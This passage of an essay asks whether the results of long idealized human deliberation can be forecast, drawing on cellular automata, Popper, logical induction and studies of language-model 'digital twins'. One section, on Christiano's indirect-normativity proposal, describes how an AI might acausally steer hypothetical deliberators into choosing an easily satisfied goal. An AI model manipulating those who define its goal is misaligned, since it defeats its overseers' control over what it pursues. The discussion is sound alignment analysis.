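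Rule 146 is a good example of what coarse-graining can achieve. A cell becomes black if it and both neighbors are black, or if it is white and exactly one neighbor is black. The resulting pattern looks random. Israeli and Goldenfeld grouped the cells in threes and colored a block black only if all three cells were black. The coarse pattern follows rule 128, under which a cell stays black only if both neighbors are also black, so a solid black region loses one cell from each end at every step. We can therefore predict, without running rule 146, that an isolated stretch of 300 black cells, or 100 blocks, will have no solid black blocks left after 50 coarse steps, or 150 steps of rule 146. The prediction doesn't cover the irregular pattern that forms around the shrinking region.

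Israeli and Goldenfeld's longer 2006 paper, *Coarse-graining of cellular automata, emergence, and the predictability of complex systems*, adds a simple model of traffic. Under rule 184, a black cell represents a car that moves one place to the right whenever that place is empty. Grouping the road into pairs of cells gives three coarse states, which correspond roughly to empty road, flowing traffic and a jam. A new rule then predicts how these regions move without following each car.

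The large-scale behavior is less predictable than the figure of 240 suggests. Coarse-graining a rule only gives a more compact description, and the new rule may be as complex as the old one. For example, when Israeli and Goldenfeld grouped the cells of rule 110 in sixes, they could merge only two of the 64 possible blocks. The resulting system had 63 states per cell and was as complex as the original.

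Israeli and Goldenfeld also found a version of rule 110 that is trivial to predict. The pattern 01010 can appear in the starting row, but rule 110 never produces it. A blurring that marks only this pattern therefore turns completely white after one step and stays white. The prediction is always correct but gives almost no information, much like Yudkowsky's forecast that something about the future would horrify people alive today. Rule 110 was the only elementary rule they knew to be proven irreducible, so their survey contains no elementary rule that is proven irreducible but can still be predicted in an informative way.

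They could build such a system by combining two rules. Each cell holds a letter, which follows rule 110, and a digit, which follows rule 128. Predicting the whole row is as hard as predicting rule 110, but someone who cares only about the digits can ignore the letters. Similarly, the livestock verdict could be forecast without following the complicated arguments if it depended on a few stable values and those arguments affected only the charter.

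Later work has not settled whether the 16 remaining rules can be coarse-grained. Song and Grochow (2020), in *An Improved Algorithm for Coarse-Graining Cellular Automata*, searched for coarse-grainings between elementary rules with blocks of up to seven cells, compared with four in the 2004 search. They found 56 new ones, all with blocks of five or six cells, but none involved the 16 rules. Israeli and Goldenfeld suspected that they had lacked the computing power to find coarse-grainings for these rules, and argued in the longer paper that almost every rule becomes simple at a large enough scale. Song and Grochow's results give that view little support, but can't refute it because the search stopped at seven cells.

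*Mastering Uncertainty* (2025) is more optimistic and attributes apparent irreducibility to our failure to find the right variables. Its example is the air in a room, where the molecules move chaotically but pressure, volume and temperature obey a simple law, pV = nRT. Such variables exist for gases, but given the 16 rules, we can't assume they always exist.

### What would make deliberation predictable

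For deliberation to be predictable in this way, there would have to be a summary of the participants that is enough to predict its own future. Suppose that the summary is the share of people opposed to raising animals for food. Each simulated year, 3% of supporters become opponents and 1% of opponents become supporters. If x₀ is the opposed share at the start, the share after t years is:

x_t = 0.75 + 0.96^t × (x₀ − 0.75)

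If 30% oppose raising animals for food at the start, about 69% will oppose it after fifty years, and if 50% oppose it at the start, about 72% will. The government could forecast a vote against the practice with one line of arithmetic, and even a large error in the opening poll would not change the predicted outcome.

The formula works only if any two groups with the same share opposed develop in the same way. Imagine that 30% of each group is opposed, but one group includes a philosopher who will think of a powerful new argument in year twelve. If the argument wins over most of her group, the share did not summarize the group well enough to predict its views. The forecaster could add more to the summary, such as how strongly people hold their views and which arguments they have heard. But if the summary has to include everything that each person might think of, predicting how it changes will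 take as much work as running the simulation.

Groups of people differ from gases because one participant's idea can spread to all the others, while no single molecule can redirect the air in a room. The group's verdict may still be predictable. Israeli and Goldenfeld describe a chaotic system that may settle into either of two regions. Its exact path depends on tiny differences at the start, but a coarse description is still enough to identify which region it is in. Similarly, a debate might shift unpredictably for decades without ever approaching a majority for the other side.

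The forecaster would also have to find the right summary and its rule. For blocks of three cells, Israeli and Goldenfeld could check a proposed coarse-graining against all 512 possible combinations of three neighboring blocks, but nobody can check every possible combination of 1,000 people. A rule like the 3% and 1% above would have to come from observing real or simulated debates, and it might fail when someone introduced an argument absent from those debates.

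### Popper on predicting future knowledge

The philosopher Karl Popper thought that new ideas put a strict limit on prediction. In *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957), he attacked the view that social scientists can discover laws of history and use them to predict its course. His argument has three main steps:

1. The growth of human knowledge strongly influences the course of history.
2. We cannot predict by scientific methods how our knowledge will grow.
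3. Therefore, we cannot predict the future course of history.

He supports the second premise by noting that if knowledge grows, "we cannot anticipate today what we shall know only tomorrow". If you could state next year's discovery in full, along with the reasons for accepting it, you would already have made it. He adds that no scientific predictor, whether a person or a calculating machine, can predict its own future results.

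Value-idealization procedures are supposed to change people's views by increasing their knowledge. If the outcome of fifty years of debate depends on an argument that nobody has thought of yet, a forecast made today can't include that argument.

But a forecaster can predict a verdict without knowing the reasons for it. Many mathematicians were confident that Fermat's last theorem was true long before Andrew Wiles proved it in the 1990s, though none of them could have written his proof. Likewise, a weak chess player can predict that a grandmaster will beat him without being able to predict the grandmaster's moves. Popper allowed for some social predictions, and meant to rule out predicting historical developments only to the extent that the growth of knowledge influences them.

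A forecaster who predicts a verdict without knowing the reasons for it needs other evidence of where those reasons will lead. Before anyone proved Fermat's theorem, for example, mathematicians had checked a great many cases of it, and chess players have records of earlier games. Someone forecasting the livestock verdict might cite the direction in which well-informed people have changed their minds so far. That evidence is weaker if an undiscovered argument could just as easily favor either side. Popper's argument is more damaging to forecasts of the charter than to forecasts of the verdict, since much of the charter's detail would depend on what the participants had learned.

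An outside predictor that thinks much faster than the participants could avoid the problem, because it may be able to work out today what they will discover in year forty. Popper's argument applies only to predicting one's own later discoveries, so it does not rule out an advanced AI predicting human deliberation.

### Logical induction

A forecaster with no shortcut can still give a probability. Ordinary probability theory makes this awkward, because it allows people to be unsure about facts but requires them to be certain of everything that follows logically from what they know. The simulation's code and data determine its output, so an ideal reasoner who had read both should already be certain of it.

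*Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) illustrates the problem with two characters. Alexei is playing a video game that he can hold entirely in his mind. He might not know which game he is playing, but he always knows how a given game would respond to each button he presses. Emmy is part of the world she reasons about, and she is too small to hold an accurate model of it. She can have logical uncertainty, which is doubt about what follows from things she already knows. Demski and Garrabrant list logical uncertainty among the major open problems for reasoners in her position, which is also the position of anyone forecasting a run too long to compute.

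The best-developed theory of logical uncertainty is logical induction, which Scott Garrabrant and four colleagues introduced in 2016. They treat probabilities as prices in an imaginary market. A share in a statement pays $1 if the statement is true, so a price of 80 cents means a probability of 80%. Each day, a theorem-proving program publishes more statements it has settled, and traders buy and sell shares in the rest. The traders are programs, and every program that can choose its trades reasonably quickly eventually takes part. Prices satisfy the logical induction criterion if no trader can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount of money.

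The Garrabrant team also gave an algorithm that meets this criterion. Each day it considers a growing list of traders, works out how they would respond to different prices, and chooses prices at which their combined trades can make almost no money, however the open statements turn out.

Suppose the market sells shares in each of an endless series of livestock simulations, and a share pays $1 if the citizens vote against raising animals for food. Results arrive long after trading begins. In the long run, 80% of the simulations end in a vote against, and no quick program can predict which ones. If the price stayed at 60 cents, a trader who kept buying would gain an average of 20 cents per share, and the total profit would grow without limit. The criterion forbids this, so the price must approach 80 cents. If simulations with many farmers usually ended in a vote in favor, some trader would exploit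 that pattern until prices reflected it too.

Under the theory, the price of each statement approaches a fixed value over time. If a quick program can list a series of provable statements, the price of the nth statement on day n approaches $1 as n grows, even when the proofs take far longer to find. For digits of pi too distant to compute in time, the price of "this digit is a 7" approaches 10 cents, assuming no quick program can find a pattern in them. The market also comes to satisfy a version of van Fraassen's reflection principle, in which today's price is close to the price the market expects later.

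These guarantees hold only in the long run. If someone replaced the prices for the first billion days with random numbers, the market would still meet the criterion, because finitely many bad prices allow only finite profits. A government that wants one forecast by the end of the month cannot know whether the market's prices have become reliable by then. The algorithm is also far too slow for practical use.

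The market also needs settled cases to learn from. A trader can keep buying overpriced shares without showing a loss until the theorem prover settles the statements. One of the 2016 results guarantees unbiased prices for a series of statements if the answer to each one arrives before the market prices the next. Without completed runs of an ambitious value-idealization procedure, the market would have to learn from something else, such as one-year simulations. It could become very good at predicting those without getting any evidence about whether people's views change direction in year thirty.

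### Christiano's unrunnable deliberation

*A formalization of indirect normativity* (Christiano, 2012) proposes controlling an AI by defining its goal through a deliberation that nobody expects to run. The title uses Nick Bostrom's term for specifying a goal by describing a process that would work it out. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, imagined a simulated person in a virtual environment who has an enormous amount of time to think and finally enters a definition of what the AI should value. The AI has to pursue whatever the person would have entered.

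The simulation would require far too much computation to run, so the AI must reason about its result. Christiano hoped this would be possible because people can already do it to some extent, and an AI of similar ability could too, perhaps by watching people or asking them questions. It might have no idea which kinds of art the simulated person would end up valuing, but be confident that the person would not want humanity to die out. Christiano claimed that, as far as he knew, the proposal was the first precisely specified goal that would not obviously lead to terrible consequences if an AI pursued it without restrictions, but he did not think it was an adequate solution to the problem of controlling AI.

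Critics discussed the idea with him in online forums. One objected that predicting such a long deliberation exactly might be infeasible, and that it is hard to say what counts as a valid approximate prediction. An approximation always drops some details, and deciding which ones don't matter seems to require knowing what people value, which the deliberation was supposed to reveal.

Christiano agreed that exact prediction was infeasible, but replied that the AI could treat the result as unknown and choose the action with the highest expected value, rather than settle on a single approximate answer. Suppose the AI thinks there is a 70% chance that the deliberators would value a plan at 10 and a 30% chance that they would value it at −100. They would probably approve, but the plan's expected value is 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 100, or −23, which is worse than the value of 0 from leaving things as they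 are.

This removes the need to define an approximate answer, but the AI's decisions now depend on how accurate its probabilities are. If the correct chance of disapproval were 5%, the same plan would be worth 4.5, and the AI should go ahead. Logical induction is one account of what makes such probabilities good, but its guarantees do not cover a single deliberation that never finishes.

In a later exchange, a critic doubted that even people can pursue goals defined this abstractly. The critic argued that our intuitions about unproved mathematical statements come from statements with short proofs or refutations, and would be of little use on arbitrary ones. Christiano thought a person could still sincerely try to maximize the output of a very elaborate reflective process. He added that the AI would need to perform really well only on nearer-term problems that matter for almost any goal, such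 as acquiring resources. His proposal therefore depends less on detailed forecasts, at least at first, but the AI must eventually decide how to use the resources it has acquired.

Another objection was that the AI might influence the deliberators, even though they exist only in a hypothetical simulation. They have a very long time to think, and may try to predict what the AI will do with each goal they could give it. If their choice depends on that prediction, the AI can affect the choice by deciding how to behave. It might adopt a policy that leads deliberators who predict it to enter a goal that is very easy to satisfy. The forum participants called this acausal control, because the AI never sends the deliberators a message.

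A participant in the discussion replied that the deliberators should take no input from the AI into their simulation and should avoid running detailed models of it. Christiano thought they would eventually do these things, once they were capable enough to do so safely, because they would control the AI by working out how it would respond to a goal. The safety of the proposal then depends on the deliberators' judgement about when they are ready. The AI's forecasting problem also becomes harder because, like the predictor facing the contrary program, the AI must predict a result that depends on its own behavior.

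Tamsin Leake, another alignment researcher, later developed a related proposal called QACI (question-answer counterfactual interval). A real person receives a question on a computer, works on it for a fixed period and stores an answer. The AI's goal then depends on what the person would have answered if the computer had held a different question. Because one answer can supply the next question, a chain of these short periods can stand in for a very long deliberation. Leake's design starts from a real event, so it doesn't need a separately built virtual world, but the AI still has to estimate answers that nobody gave.

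## How closely must a simulation match the people it stands for?

The livestock simulation uses 1,000 computer models to represent 1,000 real people. Its fidelity is how closely the models match those people, and how closely the models' influence on each other matches what happens in the people's debates. An AI that only estimated the verdict would also need some model of the participants. If the model of a farmer is slightly wrong, an argument that changes the model's output might not persuade the real farmer.

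Yudkowsky wrote that people "cannot be simulated perfectly", however much computing power is available, because random quantum events make the copy and the original drift apart. He allowed a possible exception for people who already run as software on hardware sealed off from the outside world. Even then, he thought, nobody could work out humanity's future perfectly before running the process.

He settled for forecasts of broad properties, such as his range of 78% to 82% for the share of people who agree with a proposition, and thought they might be enough for "emergency first aid". Such a forecast can be right about the group even if it is wrong about many of its members, as long as those mistakes mostly cancel out.

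### When mistakes about individuals cancel out

Suppose that 60% of the real participants would end up opposed to raising animals for food, and that the simulation has a 30% chance of getting each person's vote wrong, independently of the others and regardless of which way the person would vote. On average, the simulated share opposed is 0.6 × 0.7 + 0.4 × 0.3, or 54%. The share falls because there are more opponents to misread than supporters, but opponents are still the majority. With 1,000 participants, the simulation would get about 300 votes wrong and still have a better than 99% chance of predicting the majority correctly.

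Suppose instead that only 40% would end up opposed, and that the simulation classifies every opponent correctly but mistakes 30% of supporters for opponents. The simulated share opposed is 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.3, or 58%, so the verdict is wrong, even though the simulation gets 82% of individual votes right, compared with 70% in the first case. Accuracy about individuals is therefore a poor guide to accuracy about the group unless we also know which side the errors favor.

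Mistakes can also be shared without always leaning the same way. For example, every model might overestimate the effect of one argument, and the forecaster might not know which argument it is. If any two people's errors have a correlation of ρ, and each error has a variance of σ², the variance of the average error over n people is:

σ² × (ρ + (1 − ρ)/n)

The second term shrinks as the group grows, but ρ does not. In the earlier case, where each of 1,000 participants independently had an 80% chance of ending up opposed, the standard deviation of the opposed share was about 1.3 percentage points. With a correlation of 0.05, it is about 9 points, the same as for 20 independent people, and adding a million participants would barely reduce it.

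Yudkowsky's example covered all six billion people on the planet. With that many people, independent errors would produce a standard deviation of only about 0.0005 percentage points, so nearly all of the range from 78% to 82% allows for shared error. He gave no method for showing that the shared error would be that small.

When people talk to each other, some also affect the result more than others. In a simple model that the statistician Morris DeGroot published in 1974, each person repeatedly replaces their opinion with a weighted average of their own and other people's. The group usually settles on a weighted average of its starting opinions. If all 1,000 participants have equal influence, misjudging one person's opinion by 50 points on a 100-point scale moves the final consensus by 0.05 points. If that person has a fifth of the total influence, it moves by 10 points. A simulation could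 model most participants crudely and still do well, but only if it identified the most influential ones and modeled them accurately.

### From survey profile to emulated brain

The crudest model of a person is a demographic profile, which might give age, sex, education and region. It can reproduce differences between groups, but it can't distinguish two farmers who share a profile, even if only one of them lies awake worrying about slaughter.

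A long interview or a questionnaire with hundreds of items adds information about what a particular person values now and some of their reasons. A model built from it might predict how they would respond to a familiar argument. To predict their response to an unfamiliar one, the modeler would also need to know how the person reasons. The modeler could try to learn this by presenting new arguments to the farmer over several months and recording which ones changed his mind. He might be persuaded by evidence that fish feel pain, for example, but not by any appeal to animal rights.

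Whole brain emulation would copy the mechanism that does the reasoning. In *Whole Brain Emulation* (2008), Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom describe scanning a particular brain and running a software model that behaves in essentially the same way. They distinguish eleven levels of detail, from treating the brain as a set of functional modules to following quantum effects. The levels in between include models of networks of firing neurons, of the electrical behavior inside each cell, and of its chemistry. Most participants at the workshop behind the report guessed that an emulation would need detail in this middle range.

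Unlike a questionnaire, a successful emulation could have the ideas that the real person would have had. If a philosopher among the participants would think of a powerful new argument in year twelve, her emulation might think of it too. But nobody has emulated a human brain, and more detail does not guarantee a better forecast for a group. An ordinary opinion poll would describe the participants' present views better than 1,000 faulty emulations would.

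### Language models as stand-ins for particular people

Today's simulations use large language models. A researcher gives the model information about a real person and asks it to answer as that person would. Many researchers call the result a digital twin.

Park, Zou and colleagues (2024), in *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, built simulations of 1,052 American adults. Each person spent about two hours talking to an automated interviewer, then completed surveys and experiments, and repeated many of the same questions two weeks later. The study has since been revised to use Claude Opus 5.5, a recent model from the AI company Anthropic. On 150 questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American attitudes, these are the shares of answers that each method predicted exactly:

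- Random guessing: 35%
- Giving everyone the most common answer: 59.3%
- Simulation from demographics: 60.4%
- Simulation from the interview: 69.4%
- Simulation from the interview and survey answers: 72.8%
- The person's own answers two weeks later: 79.5%

Simulations given the demographic profile did barely better than giving everyone the most common answer. Simulations given both the interview and the survey closed about two-thirds of the gap between that baseline and how consistently people repeated their own answers. Further interviewing would probably help less, since simulations given only a fifth of the interview transcript scored 67.1%.

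For *Twin-2K-500*, Toubia, Gui and colleagues (2025) asked 2,058 Americans more than 500 questions over four sessions. They then tested digital twins on economic and psychological experiments whose answers they had held back. The twins scored 71.7%, people repeating the tasks scored 81.7%, and random guessing scored 59.2%. Guessing scores this high because close numerical answers get partial credit.

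Researchers often divide a twin's accuracy by how consistently people repeat their own answers. On this measure, the original version of Park's study reported 85%, and Toubia and colleagues reported 88%. These figures are less impressive than they sound because guesses that ignore the individual also score high. Giving everyone the most common answer would score 75% in the revised Park study, and random guessing would score 72% in Toubia's.

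In a harder test, Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, invited participants from the Twin-2K-500 project to join 19 new studies with 164 outcomes. The twins were 74.8% accurate, compared with 74.6% for simulations that used only demographics. The correlation across people between their answers and their twins' answers averaged 0.20, where 0 would mean no relationship and 1 a perfect match in who scored higher or lower. Most of the tests used GPT-4.1, an older model, but several others, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, did no better overall.

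Peng and colleagues also found that the twins' average answer missed the human average by 0.35 standard deviations. They calculate that this is about as accurate as asking ten randomly chosen people. If anything, ten is too high, because squaring the typical miss gives too little weight to the worst ones. Averaging hundreds of twins did not help much because they tended to make the same mistakes. In one of Toubia's experiments, for example, 45% of people refused a risky vaccine, but only 4% of their twins did.

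The revised Park study is more encouraging about individual differences. Its demographic simulations, like Peng's twins, agreed more often with a generic simulation than with the person they represented. But simulations built from interviews and surveys agreed with the person 73% of the time and with the generic simulation 64% of the time. The newer language model may account for some of this improvement, but the questions were also easier to answer from the material supplied. The interviews contained the answer to about one scored question in ten, and enough information to infer the answer to another four in ten. In economic games with real money, the simulations predicted participants' choices no better than guessing the average choice for everyone.

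A debate about livestock would confront people with arguments and trade-offs they had never considered. Peng's new studies and Park's games are more like such a debate than the survey questions are, so the high survey scores probably overstate how well current twins would perform in it.

Individual accuracy matters less if the goal is only to predict what share of a group gives each answer, but the results still depend on the information the model already has. In *Using AI to Simulate the Behaviour of European Populations*, Imam (2026) gave Claude Opus 5 and 5.5 the national result for a survey question and asked how the answers of a particular group, such as people of a certain age, would differ. On new questions, matching the real answers would have required moving only 3% to 4% of the predicted answers to another option. Imam's company sells simulations of this kind, but both Claude models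 did better than his own system on this test.

In *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation*, Jang, Min and colleagues (2026) gave six language models detailed profiles of South Korean citizens, but not the national result, and asked them to choose between two positions on each of eight policy questions. The share choosing each position differed from the real surveys by an average of 23 to 31 percentage points, depending on the model. In 110 comparisons where the surveys showed one demographic group favoring a position more than another, the main model tested got the direction right in 49.

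The tasks differ in other ways, but knowing the national result must have helped. In a larger set of Imam's new questions, repeating the national figure for every group was off by only 5.6 points. A forecaster of the livestock verdict could have a poll of what people think today, but there is no poll of what they would think after fifty years of reflection. Yudkowsky's range of 78% to 82% would have to come from a model without such a poll to start from.

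### Predicting how people would change

A simulation could match every participant's present opinion and still wrongly predict how they would respond to a new argument, so the two kinds of accuracy need separate tests.

Wali and Tayyab (2026), in *Before You Poll with LLMs*, used data from America in One Room, a 2019 event at which 526 American voters discussed national policy. The voters answered the same questions before and after receiving balanced briefing materials and deliberating. Their hostility towards the opposing political party fell by 0.21 points on a scale from 0 to 10. Wali and Tayyab gave the briefings to language models playing the same voters:

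- With GPT-5.1, hostility rose by 0.50 points.
- With Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B, it fell by 1.04 to 1.42 points, or five to seven times as much as among the real voters.
- With DeepSeek V3, it hardly changed.

The comparison isn't entirely fair, because the real voters talked to each other while the simulated ones only read. But when Wali and Tayyab replaced the briefings with irrelevant articles, on subjects such as pasta and chess, simulated hostility fell by 0.75 points with both GPT-5.1 and Gemini, more than three times the drop among people who had deliberated. With the real briefings, GPT-5.1's voters became more hostile, while hostility among Gemini's fell by 1.36 points, so the political content also had an effect. Wali and Tayyab conclude that policy content triggers the models' failures, and that the models fall back on stereotypes of the voters they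 are playing.

Similar problems arise when people learn what others think. In *Can LLMs Emulate Human Belief Dynamics?*, Proma, Druckman and colleagues (2026) recreated an experiment in which people rated a political statement, saw other participants' ratings and could then revise their own. They used 12 openly available models to build twins of 341 participants from demographics and personality scores. The twins' first ratings correlated with the participants' at 0.31 at most, and their revisions matched the participants' only weakly. With 11 of the 12 models, the twins also moved towards the ratings they saw more consistently than the participants did.

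Most of these models are older than the one in the revised Park study, and the profiles contained much less information. Jang and colleagues used newer models and gave them the records of 498 people who had answered the first survey in a 2017 deliberative poll about two South Korean nuclear reactors. The simulations still failed to reproduce either the panel's starting opinions or how those opinions changed. So far, language models have been considerably better at recovering what people think now than at predicting what would change their minds.

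### How errors grow during a long debate

Fifty years of debate would contain many changes of mind, and each one would affect the next. Let e₀ be the simulation's error at the start and g the factor by which it grows in each round of discussion. After n rounds, the error is:

e_n = e₀ × gⁿ

If the error starts at 1% and doubles each round, it reaches 64% after six rounds and passes 100% in the seventh. By then, the simulation is useless for forecasting the real debate. A starting model a thousand times more accurate would delay this by only about ten rounds, because doubling ten times multiplies an error by 1,024. If a round lasted a year, the starting error would have to be smaller than one part in a quadrillion for the simulation to still be useful after fifty years. No interview could provide that much precision, and probably no brain scan could either.

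Errors shrink if g is less than 1. In the earlier model, where 3% of supporters and 1% of opponents switch sides each year, g is 0.96. If the opening poll is off by ten points, the forecast for year fifty is off by only 1.3 points.

But a mistake about how people change does not fade in this way. Suppose the true rate of switching is 2% a year in each direction. Starting from 30% opposed, the share after fifty years is about 47%, not the 69% the forecaster predicted. The forecaster had the opening poll exactly right, but an error of one percentage point in each rate was enough to get the verdict wrong. If human deliberation works like this, a simulation most needs to be accurate about how people change their minds, which is where language models have done worst.

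Nobody knows the value of g for moral debate, and the evidence only weakly suggests damping. In the experiment that Proma and colleagues recreated, people tended to move modestly towards the views of those around them. This should reduce errors about individuals, but not any error that the whole group shared. The small average change in America in One Room also gives no sign of large swings, but individual voters could have moved far in opposite directions without affecting the average.

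Short experiments would struggle to show whether a simulation's errors grow or shrink, even if designed for the purpose. Over fifty rounds, an error of one point grows to 2.7 points if each round multiplies it by 1.02, and shrinks to 0.4 points if each round multiplies it by 0.98. After a single round, the two results differ by only 0.04 points, which no ordinary survey could detect. The multiplier may also vary. A debate might damp most errors for decades and then magnify one when a new argument appears. And since chance can separate two runs that start out identical, even a perfectly faithful simulation would leave some of the outcome unpredictable.

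### Simulations that might be people

Better models of people could eventually raise a moral problem, because a sufficiently detailed simulation of a person might itself be a person. Readers often asked Yudkowsky what would happen if an AI could not model people any other way. He replied that he could imagine other people, at least roughly, without creating anyone in his head. But he conceded that a rule against sentient simulations might limit how accurately an AI could predict individuals. He hoped the shared wishes of a whole population would still be predictable.

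If the simulated citizens were people, the livestock simulation would give 1,000 of them fifty years of life each and then presumably switch them off. They would not have consented to take part. Testing a forecaster would be much worse, because ruling out an error rate of 1% requires 300 completed runs, which would create 300,000 people who live for a total of 15 million years. A government that objected to factory farming on moral grounds would find it hard to justify ignoring this.

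Yudkowsky returned to the problem in December 2008 in *Nonperson Predicates*. He called it so frightening that he usually avoided discussing it, and warned that an AI trying to predict the world might form models of people "that are people themselves". This danger doesn't depend on high fidelity, because a simulation could be a person without being the same person as the one it represents, or even a good model of them.

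Yudkowsky proposed that an AI apply a test, called a nonperson predicate, to a model before running it. The predicate returns 1 for every person and either 1 or 0 for everything else, so a model that gets a 0 is definitely not a person and the AI may use it. Because the test is allowed to reject harmless models, it can leave difficult cases undecided, which makes it easier to build than a complete theory of consciousness. For example, it could immediately approve a spreadsheet of voting intentions and reject anything resembling an emulated brain. Yudkowsky hoped that quick tests would clear the great majority of models an AI needed.

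The difficult cases might be the ones that matter for moral reflection. Yudkowsky worried in 2004 that a ban on sentient simulations could introduce systematic biases or stop the extrapolation from getting started. It might also block predictions on particular questions, including what counts as a sentient simulation. To decide what to forbid, the AI would need an answer it could reach only by running models it was not yet allowed to run. He left the problem unsolved and told readers to ask him again in a year.

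Such a bias could arise in the livestock debate. Suppose people mostly turn against raising animals for food after vividly imagining what a pig feels in a slaughterhouse. A cautious test might reject any model capable of that kind of imagination, because it cannot rule out that the model itself feels something. The permitted models could follow arguments about cost, health and law but would miss the experience that changes people's minds. Every simulated citizen would then be too favorable to livestock farming, and adding more of them would not correct the shared error.

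An AI might avoid the problem by predicting the effect of the experience without reproducing it, much as a doctor can predict that an injection will hurt without feeling any pain. It could learn from real people how often a visit to a slaughterhouse changes someone's mind, and apply that rate to the simulated group. This works for experiences that people have already had and reported. But in the later years of a long reflection, the participants may have thoughts and feelings that nobody has had before, and the AI would have no reports of these to learn from.

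## Would two runs of the same procedure agree?

Suppose the government solved all these problems and copied its 1,000 citizens perfectly. It could still run the livestock simulation twice and get a ban on raising animals for food the first time and no ban the second. If that can happen, some of the uncertainty about the output comes from the procedure itself, and no forecaster could remove it with more skill, information or computing power.

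### Ignorance and variation

Two forecasters might both put the chance of a ban at 80%, for different reasons. Ana thinks about 80 in every 100 runs would end in a ban, because the debate could go either way. Ben thinks every run would reach the same verdict, because the participants' values already settle the matter, but he is only 80% sure it would be a ban.

If Ben is right that the verdict never varies, two runs will always agree. If Ana is right, both runs end in a ban with probability 0.8 × 0.8, or 64%, and both end without one with probability 0.2 × 0.2, or 4%, so they agree 68% of the time. Ben could learn from a single run how every other run would end, but Ana would have no reason to change her forecast for the next one.

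Most forecasters would be somewhere in between. Suppose one thinks the share of runs ending in a ban is equally likely to be 70% or 90%. She also puts the chance of a ban at 80%, so the variance of the yes-or-no result is 0.8 × 0.2, or 0.16. Variation between runs accounts for 0.15 of this, the average of 0.7 × 0.3 and 0.9 × 0.1. The other 0.01 comes from not knowing which share is correct. More evidence could remove the 0.01, but only a change to the procedure could remove the 0.15. Yudkowsky's "spread" includes both sources of variance.

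The amount of variation between runs depends on how the procedure is defined. Computers generate random choices from a starting number called a seed, and a program run twice on the same machine with the same seed should return the same result. If the government wrote the seed into the definition of its simulation, two runs would always agree, and any uncertainty about the result would come from ignorance rather than chance. But the verdict might then depend on a number that nobody has any reason to care about. Yudkowsky joked that the right seed might make someone ruler of Australia, and offered to choose the seeds by rolling thirteen dice. He accepted that a bird chirping outside the programmers' window could also change humanity's future.

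For a procedure that uses real people, a second run means a second group chosen at random from the same population. A debate among real people has no random seed to fix, and the same 1,000 people could not repeat it because the first debate would have changed them.

The verdict can be predictable even when individuals are not, because independent differences between 1,000 people mostly average out. Two runs would reach different verdicts only if the vote is close or something in one run moves many people in the same direction, such as a new argument or the example of people who decided first.

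### How the order of experiences could change the result

Sobel's ice-cream test varies the order of the flavors because each one can affect how the next one tastes. Cleansing the palate mostly solves that problem. In a 1994 paper on full-information theories of well-being, Sobel had argued that whole lives are much harder to compare. An ideal adviser has to know what each life open to a person would be like, and may have to live it to find out. But living each life changes the adviser before the next one. Someone who spent forty years as a monk and then forty as a stockbroker might judge both lives differently from someone who lived them in the opposite order.

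One possible remedy is to give the adviser amnesia after each life and restore all the memories at the end. Sobel doubted that this would produce a single point of view from which to compare the lives. The philosopher Connie Rosati made a related objection in 1995, arguing that what people can appreciate about a life depends partly on their character, and that no single adviser could have the character that every life calls for.

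Learning facts in a different order doesn't necessarily change a person's final view. Suppose someone starts out giving even odds that raising animals for food is wrong. One piece of evidence multiplies the odds by 4 and another halves them. The final odds are 2 to 1 in either order, as long as the strength of each piece doesn't depend on what the person has already heard.

The order of experiences matters when people's current views affect how they react to the next one. Imagine a participant who is 50% confident that raising animals for food is wrong. A visit to a slaughterhouse would raise her confidence by 20 points, and a week on a well-run farm would lower it by 20. But once she leans clearly to one side, an experience that favors the other side moves her by only 5 points. If she visits the slaughterhouse first, her confidence rises to 70% and then falls to 65%. If she starts with the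 farm, it falls to 30% and then rises to 35%, so she votes the opposite way.

This would also undermine Railton's plan to predict a large change in someone's desires by combining many small changes, because the plan works only if their order doesn't matter.

In *On the limits of idealized values*, Carlsmith notes that real values often form haphazardly. In his example, a chance meeting with a woman named Suzy leads you to follow her to Delaware, take up Stoic philosophy and make libertarian friends. He suspects the process might be just as haphazard for an idealized person, who eventually reads every book and has every experience but must still do so in some order.

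Full information may also leave a person with several ideal selves. Our livestock farmer cares about his animals, his family's land and the village that depends on it. One well-informed version of him might turn the farm into a sanctuary, another might keep a small herd and treat it well, and a third might sell the farm and campaign for rural jobs. Each would start from values he already holds and approve of how those values had developed. The farmer could choose which of them to listen to, but his choice might depend on when someone asked him.

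### Why the runs might still agree

Two runs with completely different histories could easily return the same verdict. In the earlier model, where 3% of supporters and 1% of opponents change sides each year, the opposed share moves towards 75% wherever it starts. If a scandal in year ten raised that share by 20 points, only about 4 of those points would remain by year fifty.

Yudkowsky raised a similar possibility for coherent extrapolated volition. Programmers would have to choose a first definition of volition, which the AI would use to find a better one, repeating the process until the search returned the definition it started with. He thought that different reasonable starting points might all lead to "essentially the same endpoint", or to several, each best by its own standards. An AI could survey the alternatives to see whether one clearly stood out. If none did, he was content with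 any that led to a pleasant world.

If a run ends with a person who endorses their own values, that is little evidence that other runs would end with the same values. Carlsmith points out that someone who could brainwash you into caring only about paperclips could probably also make you see the brainwashing as enlightenment. A forecaster who expects runs to agree needs evidence that they converge on the same values, not just that each run eventually settles.

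Carlsmith also considers a more modest hope, that his possible idealized selves might disagree about much but still share some views. He expects that few of them would want to eat as many bricks as possible. Similarly, the livestock runs might produce different conclusions about a complete ban, while almost all produce the conclusion that keeping hens in tiny cages is wrong. Forecasters could then be confident about the result on cages even if nobody could predict the result on the ban.

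### Parallel song markets

History happens only once, so we can't see how differently things might have turned out. To get around this, Salganik, Dodds and Watts (2006) created several histories at once in *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market*. They recruited 14,341 people, mostly through a website popular with teenagers, and let them listen to 48 songs by unknown bands and download the ones they liked.

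The two experiments had 7,149 and 7,192 participants. In each one, about 1,400 people chose songs without knowing what anyone else had chosen. The rest joined one of eight "worlds" of about 700 people, where they could see how often earlier participants in the same world had downloaded each song. Every song started with no downloads, and people were assigned to worlds at random.

To measure unpredictability, the researchers took a song's share of all downloads in each world and calculated the average difference between every pair of worlds:

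u = average of |mⱼ − mₖ| over all 28 pairs of worlds

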